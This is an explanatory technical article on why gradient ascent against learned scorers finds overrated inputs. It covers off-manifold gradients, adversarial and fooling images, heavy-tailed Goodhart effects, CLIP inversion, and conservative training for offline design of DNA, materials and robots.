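In a ReLU network, noisy copies that stay in the original input's linear region add no information. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) gave this explanation in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* and tested different noise levels on 1,000 photographs. They used a variant that multiplies each copy's gradient by the noise added to that copy. To test the resulting heat maps, they replaced the areas marked as most important with random pixels and tracked the classifier's score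 for its original answer. A lower number in the table means the score dropped more, so the map had found areas that mattered more.

| Noise level σ | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

Raising the noise from 0.0001 to 0.01 didn't help, but raising it to 0.5 clearly did. At a noise level of 2, the copies are so far from the photograph that their gradients carry little information about it. The best level varied between photographs, and choosing it separately for each lowered the figures to 19.55 and 19.30.

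Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that after averaging, the smoothed gradient no longer describes the original network faithfully. This is a serious drawback for explanation, but it may be an advantage in optimisation, where the aim is to find a good input rather than to reproduce every fluctuation in the score.

Averaging gradients across copies doesn't help when they all point off the data manifold in the same direction. For example, the score x₁ + 0.3x₂ has gradient (1, 0.3) everywhere, so averaging doesn't change it.

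### Directions the data never use

A component like that 0.3 can be left over from before training. Take a linear scorer s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and train it on the squared error. The derivative of the error with respect to w₂ is

∂L/∂w₂ = (2/N) Σᵢ (s(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ₂

where xᵢ₂ is the second part of training input i. If every xᵢ₂ is 0, this derivative is 0 however wrong the scores are. Training brings w₁ to 1 but never changes w₂, which keeps its random starting value, say 0.3.

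Testing on held-out data can't detect the problem, because x₂ is 0 there too. But gradient ascent with η = 0.1 adds 0.03 to x₂ at every step, so after 100 steps x₂ is 3, even though it is 0 in every training example.

Weight decay removes the leftover component by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step, and it is a common technique. The data keep pulling w₁ back towards 1, but nothing opposes the shrinking of w₂. If each step multiplies w₂ by 0.999, it falls from 0.3 to 0.002 in 5,000 steps.

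Small starting weights that training leaves unchanged add up when there are many directions in which the data doesn't vary. Suppose images have 10,000 pixels but vary in only 100 directions. A typical starting weight is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is negligible by itself. Across the 9,900 unused directions, however, the leftover weights form a vector of length 0.01 × √9,900, or about 1. If the part of the gradient that training shaped also has length 1, the whole gradient points 45° away from the directions in which the data varies.

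Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the data have d dimensions, of which ℓ are unused, and that training changes only the weights going into the hidden units. Each training update to a unit's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component in the unused directions. If k of the m hidden units are on for a given input, the part of the gradient in the unused directions has length at least

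√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). When half the units are on and 99% of the dimensions are unused, this is about 0.5. The bound holds for any number of training examples and any length of training.

Melamed and colleagues proved that a small change to the input can alter the network's answer when there are many more unused dimensions than hidden units and enough suitable units are switched on. A large gradient alone doesn't prove this, because the gradient might change a short distance from the input. Moving in a single direction, perpendicular to all the data, alters the answer for every input on the data subspace, though the distance required depends on the input.

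Smaller starting weights or weight decay also provably reduce the leftover gradient. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, T training steps multiply the upper bound on its length by (1 − ηλ)^T. In an experiment with a three-layer network and digits restricted to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights meant that changes outside those dimensions had to be larger to fool the network, but had almost no effect on the size of the changes needed inside them.

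Real data vary slightly even in the less important directions. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 90% of the variation and 216 for 95%, which leaves 5% spread across the others. The data manifold is also curved, so a direction that leads away from it at one photograph may run along it at another. Melamed and colleagues left the curved case as an open problem.

### Gradients for impossible DNA

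DNA comes close to the simple linear case because its usual encoding leaves one direction unused at each position. Each position holds one of four letters, encoded as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for C and so on. The four numbers always add up to 1, so they lie on a simplex, a flat three-dimensional shape in four-dimensional space. DNA sequences therefore never vary in the direction that raises all four numbers together, but the network's gradient still has a component in that direction.

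*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this component by subtracting the mean of the four gradient entries at each position. For example, the entries for A, C, G and T might be 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. This gradient points 73° away from the simplex because it favours increasing all four letters at once, whereas in a real sequence one letter can only replace another. Subtracting the mean, 0.6, leaves 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and 0, so in this approximation A is the best choice and G the worst.

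In networks trained on artificial 200-letter sequences containing known patterns, this angle exceeded 60° at about 5–15% of positions, 45° at 10–20% and 30° at 20–40%. Networks trained on real protein-binding data gave similar results. A random direction in four dimensions exceeds these angles in about 6%, 18% and 39% of cases, so by this measure the gradients were hardly better aligned with the simplex than chance. Many of the large angles may matter little, though, because they can occur where the gradient is small.

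Larger random starting weights made the angles larger, as the linear example predicts. Subtracting the mean made the gradients match the hidden patterns better. It also improved gradients that the researchers had already averaged over noisy copies, which is direct evidence that averaging does not remove the off-simplex fault.

Protein designers who use softmax avoid this fault, because a gradient component that is equal for all the amino acids at a position cancels when it passes back through softmax. But the training sequences lie only at the corners of the simplex, where one amino acid has a proportion of 1. At the mixtures in between, there is still no training data to constrain the gradient.

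### Gradients that follow the data

Classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs often have "perceptually aligned" gradients, which look like the object in the picture. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains these gradients by off-manifold robustness, which means that noise that moves an image off the data manifold changes the network's output much less than noise in general does.

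Let u be random noise and u_off its component perpendicular to the manifold. Off-manifold robustness is measured by the average of (s(x + u_off) − s(x))² divided by the average of (s(x + u) − s(x))². A low ratio means high robustness.

For very small noise, the change in the score is the gradient multiplied by the noise, so the ratio becomes

|∇s_off|² / |∇s|²

which is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. This gives Srinivas and colleagues' main theorem: in the limit of small noise, a network is robust to off-manifold noise exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold. For the gradient (1, 0.3), the ratio is 0.09/1.09, or about 8%.

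The usual methods of making a network robust penalise sensitivity equally in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that they mainly reduce it in off-manifold directions, for much the same reason that weight decay removes w₂ but not w₁. The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but removing the slope off the manifold doesn't make it less accurate on the training data. They proved this for linear models, but their evidence for deep networks is experimental.

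They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of regularisation. The methods included penalties on gradient size, training with random noise, and adversarial training. They also tested networks on ImageNet. To separate noise along the manifold from noise off it, they estimated the manifold's local directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them.

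To measure perceptual alignment, they compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable. They made the comparison with a standard neural-network measure of visual similarity. The diffusion model is a substitute for the best possible classifier, whose gradient would be the ideal comparison but which nobody has.

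The CIFAR-10 results fell into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** With little or no regularisation, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. Their gradients looked little like the diffusion model's.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more regularisation, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. The networks remained accurate, and their gradients looked most like the diffusion model's. (The name refers to the best possible classifier, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal.)
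- **Excessive robustness.** With still more, sensitivity along the manifold fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply and the gradients became less like the diffusion model's.

A smoother score is not always more useful for optimisation. If a network is too robust, its output barely responds to the changes that turn one real object into another, which are the changes an optimiser needs to find.

The theorem also covers only very small changes to inputs on the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied inputs far from it. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent until a CIFAR-10 classifier was at least 90% confident in a chosen class. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072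 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

The starting images already varied in all 3,072 dimensions, and ascent on an ordinary network barely had to move them, so the figure of 3,060 mostly reflects the starting noise. It still shows that almost any noise image is close to another that the network classifies with high confidence.

Across 18 networks, the images that a network classified confidently varied in fewer dimensions and lay further from the starting noise if the network was harder to fool with small changes. For the most robust networks, these images varied in about 250 dimensions on average. One of these networks produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses, the classes whose images varied in the fewest dimensions (80, 133 and 140). For most other classes, even the most robust networks produced images that looked like noise.

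## Why does climbing the score find inputs that score high and are bad?

Any score is the sum of the true objective and an error:

s(x) = q(x) + e(x)

The error e(x) is positive where the scorer overrates an input and negative where it underrates one. The gradient of the score is ∇s = ∇q + ∇e, so a rise in the error counts for as much in gradient ascent as an equal rise in the true value. In the one-dimensional example, the true value falls with slope −1 beyond x = 1 while the error rises with slope 2, so the score rises with slope 1 and gradient ascent keeps increasing x.

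In an input with thousands of parts, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. If ∇q and ∇e are perpendicular, a small step along ∇s raises the true value q by η|∇q|² and the error e by η|∇e|². If ∇e is three times as long as ∇q, the error accounts for 90% of the rise in the score. People usually start from their best known inputs, where ∇q is likely to be short because they have already made the easy improvements, while nothing similar shortens ∇e.

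In this calculation the true value still rises a little. It falls if the error gradient points against the true gradient strongly enough that ∇q · ∇e < −|∇q|². It also tends to fall over many steps, because good inputs are rare. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and most chains of amino acids do nothing useful, so moving far in a direction unrelated to q usually leads away from the good inputs.

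Ordinary training doesn't directly reduce ∇e, but *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes a method that trains the scorer to match the true function's gradients, using pairs of inputs and their values. Training starts with artificial functions and ends with the real data. Far from those data, the result depends on how closely the artificial functions resemble the true one.

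### How much of a high score is error?

Picking the best-scoring input from a list also favours positive errors. Suppose 10,000 designs are equally good, and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The design with the highest score then has an error of about 3.9.

When designs differ in quality, whether choosing higher scores finds better ones depends on how common very large errors are. If the true values and the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, then on average half of a high score's excess over the mean comes from the design's true value. Choosing higher scores therefore still finds better designs in this case.

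Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting designs by score can fail completely when the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. As the score required for acceptance rises, the average true value of the accepted designs approaches the average for all designs, because almost every extremely high score comes from a huge error. If large errors are rare enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted designs instead grows without limit. Both results assume that errors are independent of true values, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false for real reward models.

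### Why random tests miss the problem

For example, a linear scorer might take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and each value may change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to see.

Moving a value in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the score. Doing this for all 150,528 values adds about 1.5. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by √150,528 × 0.00001, or about 0.004, which is smaller by a factor of √d, about 388. Even the best of a million random combinations of moves would raise the score by only about 0.019.

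The picture looks almost the same in every case. If the true objective is a person's judgement of the picture, nearly all of the 1.5 is error. Someone who tested the scorer on randomly altered pictures would conclude that changes of this size hardly affect the score.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this argument to explain why tiny changes can fool image classifiers. It tests the argument on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much.

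Training two deeper networks on digits with random changes of the same size gave little protection, because random changes almost never resemble the worst one. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the digits altered using the gradient, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), changing each input value by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute weights can turn a linear score s into −s. In the example, that sum is about 150, so moving every value by 0.01 can turn a score of 0.75 into −0.75.

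Deep networks aren't linear, even over such short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an altered image usually lies in a different linear region from the original, and that the line towards it crosses more borders between regions than a line in a random direction. The formula therefore can't predict exactly how far a deep network's score will move. However, search can still outperform random changes across several regions, because an optimiser can recalculate the gradient as it goes.

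### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people couldn't recognise but that classifiers assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence. Their methods included gradient ascent and an evolutionary algorithm that selected images for high confidence, so finding such images doesn't require a gradient.

The evolutionary search reached much higher confidence when a small network generated each image than when the search varied every pixel separately. With separate pixels, the median confidence across 1,000 classes was 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The small network turned a pixel's coordinates into a colour, which favours symmetry and repetition. With this network, the median was 88% after 5,000 generations.

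Users of the website Picbreeder had already made recognisable pictures with this second kind of description by choosing which images to vary next. The description could therefore produce recognisable pictures, but a search guided by the classifier's confidence instead of human choices mostly found unrecognisable ones.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" attributes these inputs mainly to the fact that a classifier only has to tell classes apart. Its "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and its "starfish" had orange on blue, but neither had the object's overall shape. Many images repeated one pattern, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Extra stitching can therefore raise the score without making the image look more like a baseball.

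Different networks share some errors, so averaging several scorers doesn't fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues showed the images to a second network with the same design but different starting weights. It gave the same label to about 64% of those made for ImageNet classifiers, but both networks were more than 99% confident in only about 6%. Targeting the average confidence of three networks with different designs made the search harder, but the search still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

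Google engineers made such searches famous with the DeepDream pictures. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained that turning random noise into an image of a banana works poorly unless the image is also constrained to share some statistics of natural images, such as neighbouring pixels being similar. This constraint produced recognisable objects, but the dumbbells had arms attached, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. Making the images more natural wouldn't fix this error, because arms holding dumbbells are typical of the training photographs.

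Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that unconstrained ascent fills an image with high-frequency patterns. They attributed these partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses the high-frequency patterns but also blurs real edges. Randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each step favours features that still score high after small changes.

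Olah and colleagues also had the optimiser adjust the strength of each spatial frequency in the image instead of each pixel, after rescaling the frequencies to have equal energy. This change of coordinates leaves the highest-scoring images the same but alters the direction of steepest ascent. The pictures improved and developed faster. They couldn't tell whether the search was taking a faster route to the same maxima or reaching different ones.

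### Direct Ascent Synthesis

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to give matching pictures and captions similar internal representations. That similarity can serve as a score for how well a picture fits a caption. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) adjusted pixels to raise this score and obtained images related to their captions. Some were sexually explicit, even for captions as harmless as "a beautiful landscape".

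Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained more natural-looking pictures from CLIP without using an image generator. Their method builds the picture from many grids of colour values, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ UᵣPᵣ)

Here Pᵣ is the grid with r rows and r columns, Uᵣ enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the grids at once. Before each scoring, the method randomly shifts the picture and adds noise.

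The coarse grids help because each of their values affects many pixels. The 1 by 1 grid has one value per colour, which affects all 50,176 pixels. Apart from the tanh, the gradient for that value is the sum of the gradients for all the pixels. Suppose each pixel's gradient has a shared part c and a random part of typical size 10c. In the sum, the shared parts add up to 50,176c, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about 2,240c, so the shared total is about 22 times as large as the random remainder. This is the same square-root arithmetic as in the linear example, but here it favours broad structure over static.

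The finest grid can produce any pattern of pixels, so fooling images are still possible, and some may score higher than the natural-looking pictures. The search reaches different images because it takes a different route. Fort and Whitaker used the method to generate images from text and to transfer styles between pictures. The results had roughly the 1/f² spectrum of natural photographs, in which detail at ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the power.

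In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) compared this method with direct pixel search and with their own method, which represents the picture as a small network that turns coordinates into colours and adjusts coarse features before fine ones. The full version also starts from a blurred photograph with a similar caption and uses real photographs to guide the search. For 10,000 captions, they measured how well the pictures matched the captions according to CLIP. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower distance means more realistic pictures.

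| Search | Distance from real pictures | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels directly | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Many resolutions, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Many resolutions, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| Small network, random start | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| Small network, guided by photographs | 72.5 | 38.6 |

Direct pixel search had by far the highest similarity but poor realism, which D'Orazio and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the caption. Adding guidance from photographs to their own method made the pictures more realistic but lowered the similarity from 46.9 to 38.6. Choosing between these searches by score alone would have meant choosing direct pixel search, despite its poor realism.

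Using many resolutions isn't enough by itself. In the table, the method with one CLIP model did worse than direct pixel search on both measures. Using three models improved it considerably, probably because the models share only some of their errors. All these distances were much larger than the range of about 12 to 28 for trained image generators.

A separate test on 1,000 captions gives clearer evidence that the route the optimisation takes affects the result. When D'Orazio and colleagues let their method adjust coarse and fine features at the same time, the distance rose from 107.1 to 185.1 and the similarity fell from 38.8 to 30.5. They kept the same scorer and the same kind of network to describe the picture.

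In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the multi-resolution method to Gemma 3, a model that reads both text and images. They optimised pictures to match the model's internal representation of a word, then asked GPT-5, which played no part in the optimisation, what the pictures showed. Given a hint such as "animal", GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from the first layer. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals.

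Some of the pictures contained words describing the concept, which can raise the match without depicting it. People would also struggle to recognise many of the pictures that GPT-5 recognised. A second model is therefore a useful check on the first, but it can't replace human judgement when people are the intended audience. Wybitul and colleagues add that their constraints may sometimes be too strict and hide genuine matches that don't fit the kind of picture the method favours.

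### Keeping the search near the data

The simplest constraint is to stop after a few steps. Another is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting input x₀, so that the optimiser maximises s(x) − λ|x − x₀|². In the one-dimensional example, where s(x) = x and the search starts at 0.9, the penalised score is highest at x = 0.9 + 1/(2λ).

| Penalty λ | Chosen x | True value if q turns down at 1 | True value if q keeps rising |
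|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

With λ = 5, the search stops at the best input if q starts to fall beyond x = 1, but if q keeps rising, the search misses an improvement of 0.9 that it would have found with λ = 0.5. Choosing λ well therefore requires knowing what q does beyond x = 1. Limiting the number of steps has the same problem, since one step of 0.1 also leads to x = 1.0.

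A trust region is a hard limit on how far the input may move. It works only if the distance measure reflects real differences between inputs. With many dimensions, even a small region can contain inputs that exploit the scoring function. In the linear image example, the score rose by 1.5 although none of the 150,528 colour values moved by more than 0.01.

When the optimiser changes a generative model instead of a single input, developers often penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million once in a trillion outputs. A new model could produce outputs with errors that large once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave like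 the original. Its average score would rise by about 20, its KL divergence would be only about 0.00015, and its average true value would hardly change.

The penalty works better if large errors are rare. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit, errors and true values are independent, and neither is heavy-tailed. They also note that capping the KL divergence, instead of penalising it, limits how much the average true value can improve. A bounded score would prevent failures in which rare outputs have enormous scores.

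A generative model can also confine the search to realistic inputs. If a generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, the optimiser can adjust z to raise s(G(z)), so the search covers only pictures that G can make. According to a reply in the forum thread *Attempting to generate images using nothing but CLIP*, artists combined CLIP with existing generators in this way in 2021. *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025) describes a related search over the short codes that an image compressor uses. This search can start from random codes and still produce pictures that match a caption.

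A trained generator makes it harder to tell what the scorer contributed. If a search for "dumbbell" returns a perfect photograph, the generator may have supplied most of it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) raises this problem and uses a weaker constraint. It fixes how much of each spatial frequency an image contains and optimises only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. This preserves one statistic of natural images without a trained generator.

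Realistic pictures can also reveal faults in the scorer. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025), a diffusion model generated images whose CLIP representations very closely matched those of real photographs, but human ratings showed that the images could be more realistic. The paper suggests that part of the reason may be imperfections in CLIP's representation, which can be nearly the same for a real photograph and a flawed picture.

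### Does staying close to the data rule out anything new?

All these constraints favour inputs that resemble the training data, so critics can object that they sacrifice quality for typicality. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes this dilemma in protein design. Finding a protein with a property value beyond any in the data requires searching away from the data, where the scorer is least reliable. A designer who trusts the scorer too much there will get bad proteins.

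*CAD-Prompted Generative Models* (2024) measured a similar trade-off in bicycle images by giving an image generator drawings of existing designs to follow. As the drawings' weight increased, the images seemed more feasible but less novel, and the correlation between feasibility and novelty was −0.73. Novelty clearly fell once the weight passed a point somewhere between 0.35 and 0.51, so a light constraint may reduce novelty only slightly.

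How much real improvement a constraint prevents also depends on which directions it blocks. Suppose the score is x₁ + 0.3x₂, the true objective is x₁, and real inputs always have x₂ = 0. Holding x₂ at 0 then removes only error, and the optimiser can still raise x₁ beyond any value in the data. A limit on the total distance from the data would restrict both x₁ and x₂. In practice, it is hard to find out which directions, like x₂, raise the score without improving the true objective.

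Some kinds of novelty don't require an unprecedented property value. Fannjiang and Listgarten note that a protein can have a new sequence but a familiar structure and function, which may be enough to avoid a patent. The objection is strongest for what they call radical novelty, such as an enzyme for a reaction that no known protein can catalyse.

For more ambitious searches, Fannjiang and Listgarten discuss building known facts into the scorer. Image networks, for example, are structured to reflect that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. Such facts can make predictions more reliable beyond the data, as long as they hold there. Designers can also estimate the scorer's uncertainty and decide how much risk to take, but those estimates may be wrong far from the data.

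Measuring the true objective during the search is a more direct solution. *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) considers searches that can do this, and tests its method on simulators and physical systems that a computer can measure automatically. In the one-dimensional example, a single measurement at x = 1.5 would return either 0.5 or 1.5, showing whether to turn back or keep climbing.

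## What happens when gradients are used to design materials and proteins?

Offline model-based optimisation starts from a fixed table of past designs and their measured values, and researchers test new designs only after the search ends. On standard benchmarks, gradient ascent on a scorer fitted to the table sometimes finds designs far better than any in the table, but sometimes returns designs worse than its starting points.

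### Plain ascent on eight tasks

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides eight tasks for comparing methods. In one, the goal is to find the chemical formula of a material that superconducts at a high temperature. Two involve designing short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a given protein, and two involve designing the body of a simulated four-legged robot (Ant or D'Kitty). In the Hopper task, the design is the list of 5,126 weights in a neural network that controls a hopping robot.

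For plain ascent, the researchers took the 128 best designs in the table and moved each one 200 steps along the scorer's input gradient. They then found the true value of each result and kept the highest. On their scale, 0 is the worst value in the full dataset and 1 is the best, but on most tasks the table given to the optimiser leaves out the best designs. The figures are averages over eight runs.

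| Task | Best design in the table | Plain ascent | Ascent on the lowest of five scorers | Conservative Objective Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| Neural network layout | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductors | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
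| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |

Plain ascent more than doubled the best known value for eight-letter DNA and made clear gains on ten-letter DNA and superconductors. On Ant, however, the best of the 128 optimised robots had about half the value of the best starting robot. On four of the eight tasks, returning the starting designs unchanged would have been better, although the difference was tiny on two of them.

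Much of this is probably explained by how well the table covers the possible designs. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the table contains about half of them, so any sequence the search returns is likely to be close to several measured ones. An Ant body is a list of 60 numbers. Trying two values for each would take 2⁶⁰ designs, about a billion billion, but the dataset has only 25,009. The robots' performance is also very sensitive to small changes. For example, turning one of D'Kitty's front legs slightly can ruin a good design.

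No laboratory made the new materials in the superconductor task, so their "true" values are themselves predictions. They come from a random forest, a model that averages the measurements of known materials with similar properties. It had more data than the scorer, and its ranking of held-out materials correlated at 0.92 with the real ranking. But an average can't fall outside the range of the measurements, so even an absurd formula gets a value within that range. The robot tasks instead use a physics simulator, which can give a bad design a very low value.

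Trabucco and colleagues explain that a search without new measurements can beat the best design in the table when a design's true value is the sum of the values of its separate parts. Suppose one design has an excellent first half and a useless second half, worth 1 + 0, and another has the reverse, worth 0 + 1. A scorer that has learned the value of each half from the table can correctly predict that combining the good halves gives 2, although no design in the table is worth more than 1.

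Reporting the best of 128 designs also makes every method look better. On Hopper, the median design from plain ascent had a value of only 0.092, compared with 1.035 for the best. A laboratory that could build only one design would care much more about the typical result.

The table's fourth column shows the effect of an easy improvement, which is to have the optimiser maximise the lowest of several scores. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kolli, 2023) points out that a bad design can then fool the optimiser only if every scorer overrates it. But the search can oscillate as the lowest score switches from one scorer to another. Using five scorers rescued the molecule task, but the result on Ant was still below the starting value, which suggests that the scorers shared many of their errors.

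### Lowering the scores that ascent finds

Conservative Objective Models, the method in the table's last column, changes how the scorer is trained and leaves the search almost as simple as before. Trabucco and colleagues repeat three steps throughout training:

1. Pick designs from the table and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each, using the scorer as it currently stands.
2. Treat the endpoints as suspect, because they are the inputs whose scores an optimiser would exploit.
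3. Update the weights to fit the measurements, while lowering the scores of the endpoints relative to the scores of the designs in the table.

The loss is

L = ½ mean[(s(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²] + α (mean s(x̂ᵢ) − mean s(xᵢ))

where x̂ᵢ is the endpoint of the ascent from xᵢ. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second term falls when endpoints score lower or real designs score higher. The number α sets how much this matters compared with accuracy.

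Without the reward for scoring real designs highly, the penalty on the endpoints would lower the scores of real designs too, since the same weights produce both. If the network could set every score independently, the reward would make the loss lowest when each real design scored yᵢ + α. This side effect is harmless because adding the same amount to every real design's score doesn't change their order.

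The loss doesn't specify correct scores for the endpoints, so a large α could push their scores down much too far. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically. They choose a limit τ on how far the average endpoint score may exceed the average score in the table. The method increases α while the gap is above τ and decreases it when the gap falls below. For tasks with continuous inputs, τ is half a standard deviation of the measured values.

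In the one-dimensional example, the data lie between 0 and 1 and the scorer has learned s(x) = x. If the designs are evenly spread, their average score is 0.5. Eleven steps of 0.1 raise each design by 1.1, so the endpoints average 1.6. The limit allows the two averages to differ by only about 0.14, so α grows until the score flattens or bends downwards beyond the data. That is right if the true value falls beyond x = 1, but it suppresses a correct prediction if the true value keeps rising.

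After training, the search starts from the best known designs and takes 50 steps, as in training. Using the same number of steps keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the scores. Trabucco and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the average score of the endpoints doesn't exceed their average true value. The proof assumes a simplified theory of how neural networks train and a true objective that doesn't change too steeply. The result covers only the average, so the scorer can still overrate individual endpoints.

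The method found designs better than any in the table on all eight tasks. On Ant it reached 0.944, compared with 0.293 for plain gradient ascent, and on Hopper it doubled the best known value. It was also less sensitive to the number of search steps. With the conservative scorer, the true value of the designs stayed high as the search continued, whereas with an ordinary scorer it rose at first and soon dropped.

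On superconductors, the best design from the conservative scorer reached 0.439, compared with 0.518 for plain gradient ascent. Even the median design from plain ascent, at 0.476, beat the conservative scorer's best. Conservative training also doesn't make most designs good. The median Hopper controller scored 0.375, well below the 1.0 already in the table.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that the method covers only the small part of the out-of-distribution region that a few steps of gradient ascent reach. An optimiser that moves differently could still find overrated inputs elsewhere. The paper describes this ascent as running on a scorer trained without the penalty, but in the original method it runs for 50 steps on the current scorer, which is trained with the penalty.

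The model's behaviour in other regions can be ignored only as long as the search matches the procedure used in training. Yao and colleagues tested Conservative Objective Models on the Branin function, a standard two-input test problem, where the best design in the table was worth −13. The single design the method returned was worth about −3,100 on average. The function never goes below about −308 within its permitted input range, so the search must have left that range. Plain ascent also did badly, but reached −245. However, across Yao and colleagues' eight tasks, the conservative method had the second-best average rank of 16 methods when each could propose only one design.

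### Constraining the weights, the search or the slope

Dao and colleagues' own remedy is a penalty that doesn't depend on any particular search. They call a scorer sharp if a small change to its weights w can greatly change its average score on the data. If the change δ has length at most ρ, the largest possible effect is approximately

ρ |∇_w mean s(xᵢ; w)|

because the average score changes most when δ points along its gradient. Training then keeps this quantity below a chosen limit.

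This is a gradient with respect to the weights, not the input gradient that the optimiser follows. The argument for limiting it assumes that some small change to the weights would turn the scorer into the true objective. If no small change affects the scores much, the scorer must already be close to that objective. Adding the penalty to existing methods often improved their results, by up to 9.6%.

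The penalty relies on a weak assumption, that a small change in the weights would make the scorer correct. It also measures only the average score on the data, so it fails to correct some errors. In the earlier linear scorer w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₂ = 0 in every training input, changing w₂ doesn't affect any score in the table. The penalty therefore does nothing to reduce the leftover 0.3 that leads gradient ascent off the data manifold. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows that a scorer's outputs on the data can be insensitive to its weights while its input gradient is still misleading.

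Yao and colleagues constrain the search instead. They train a second network, a source critic c, to give higher values to designs in the table than to designs that the search proposes. The search may then use only designs that the critic rates at least as highly as the average design in the table. To apply this limit, the optimiser climbs

s(x) − λ (mean c(xᵢ) − c(x))

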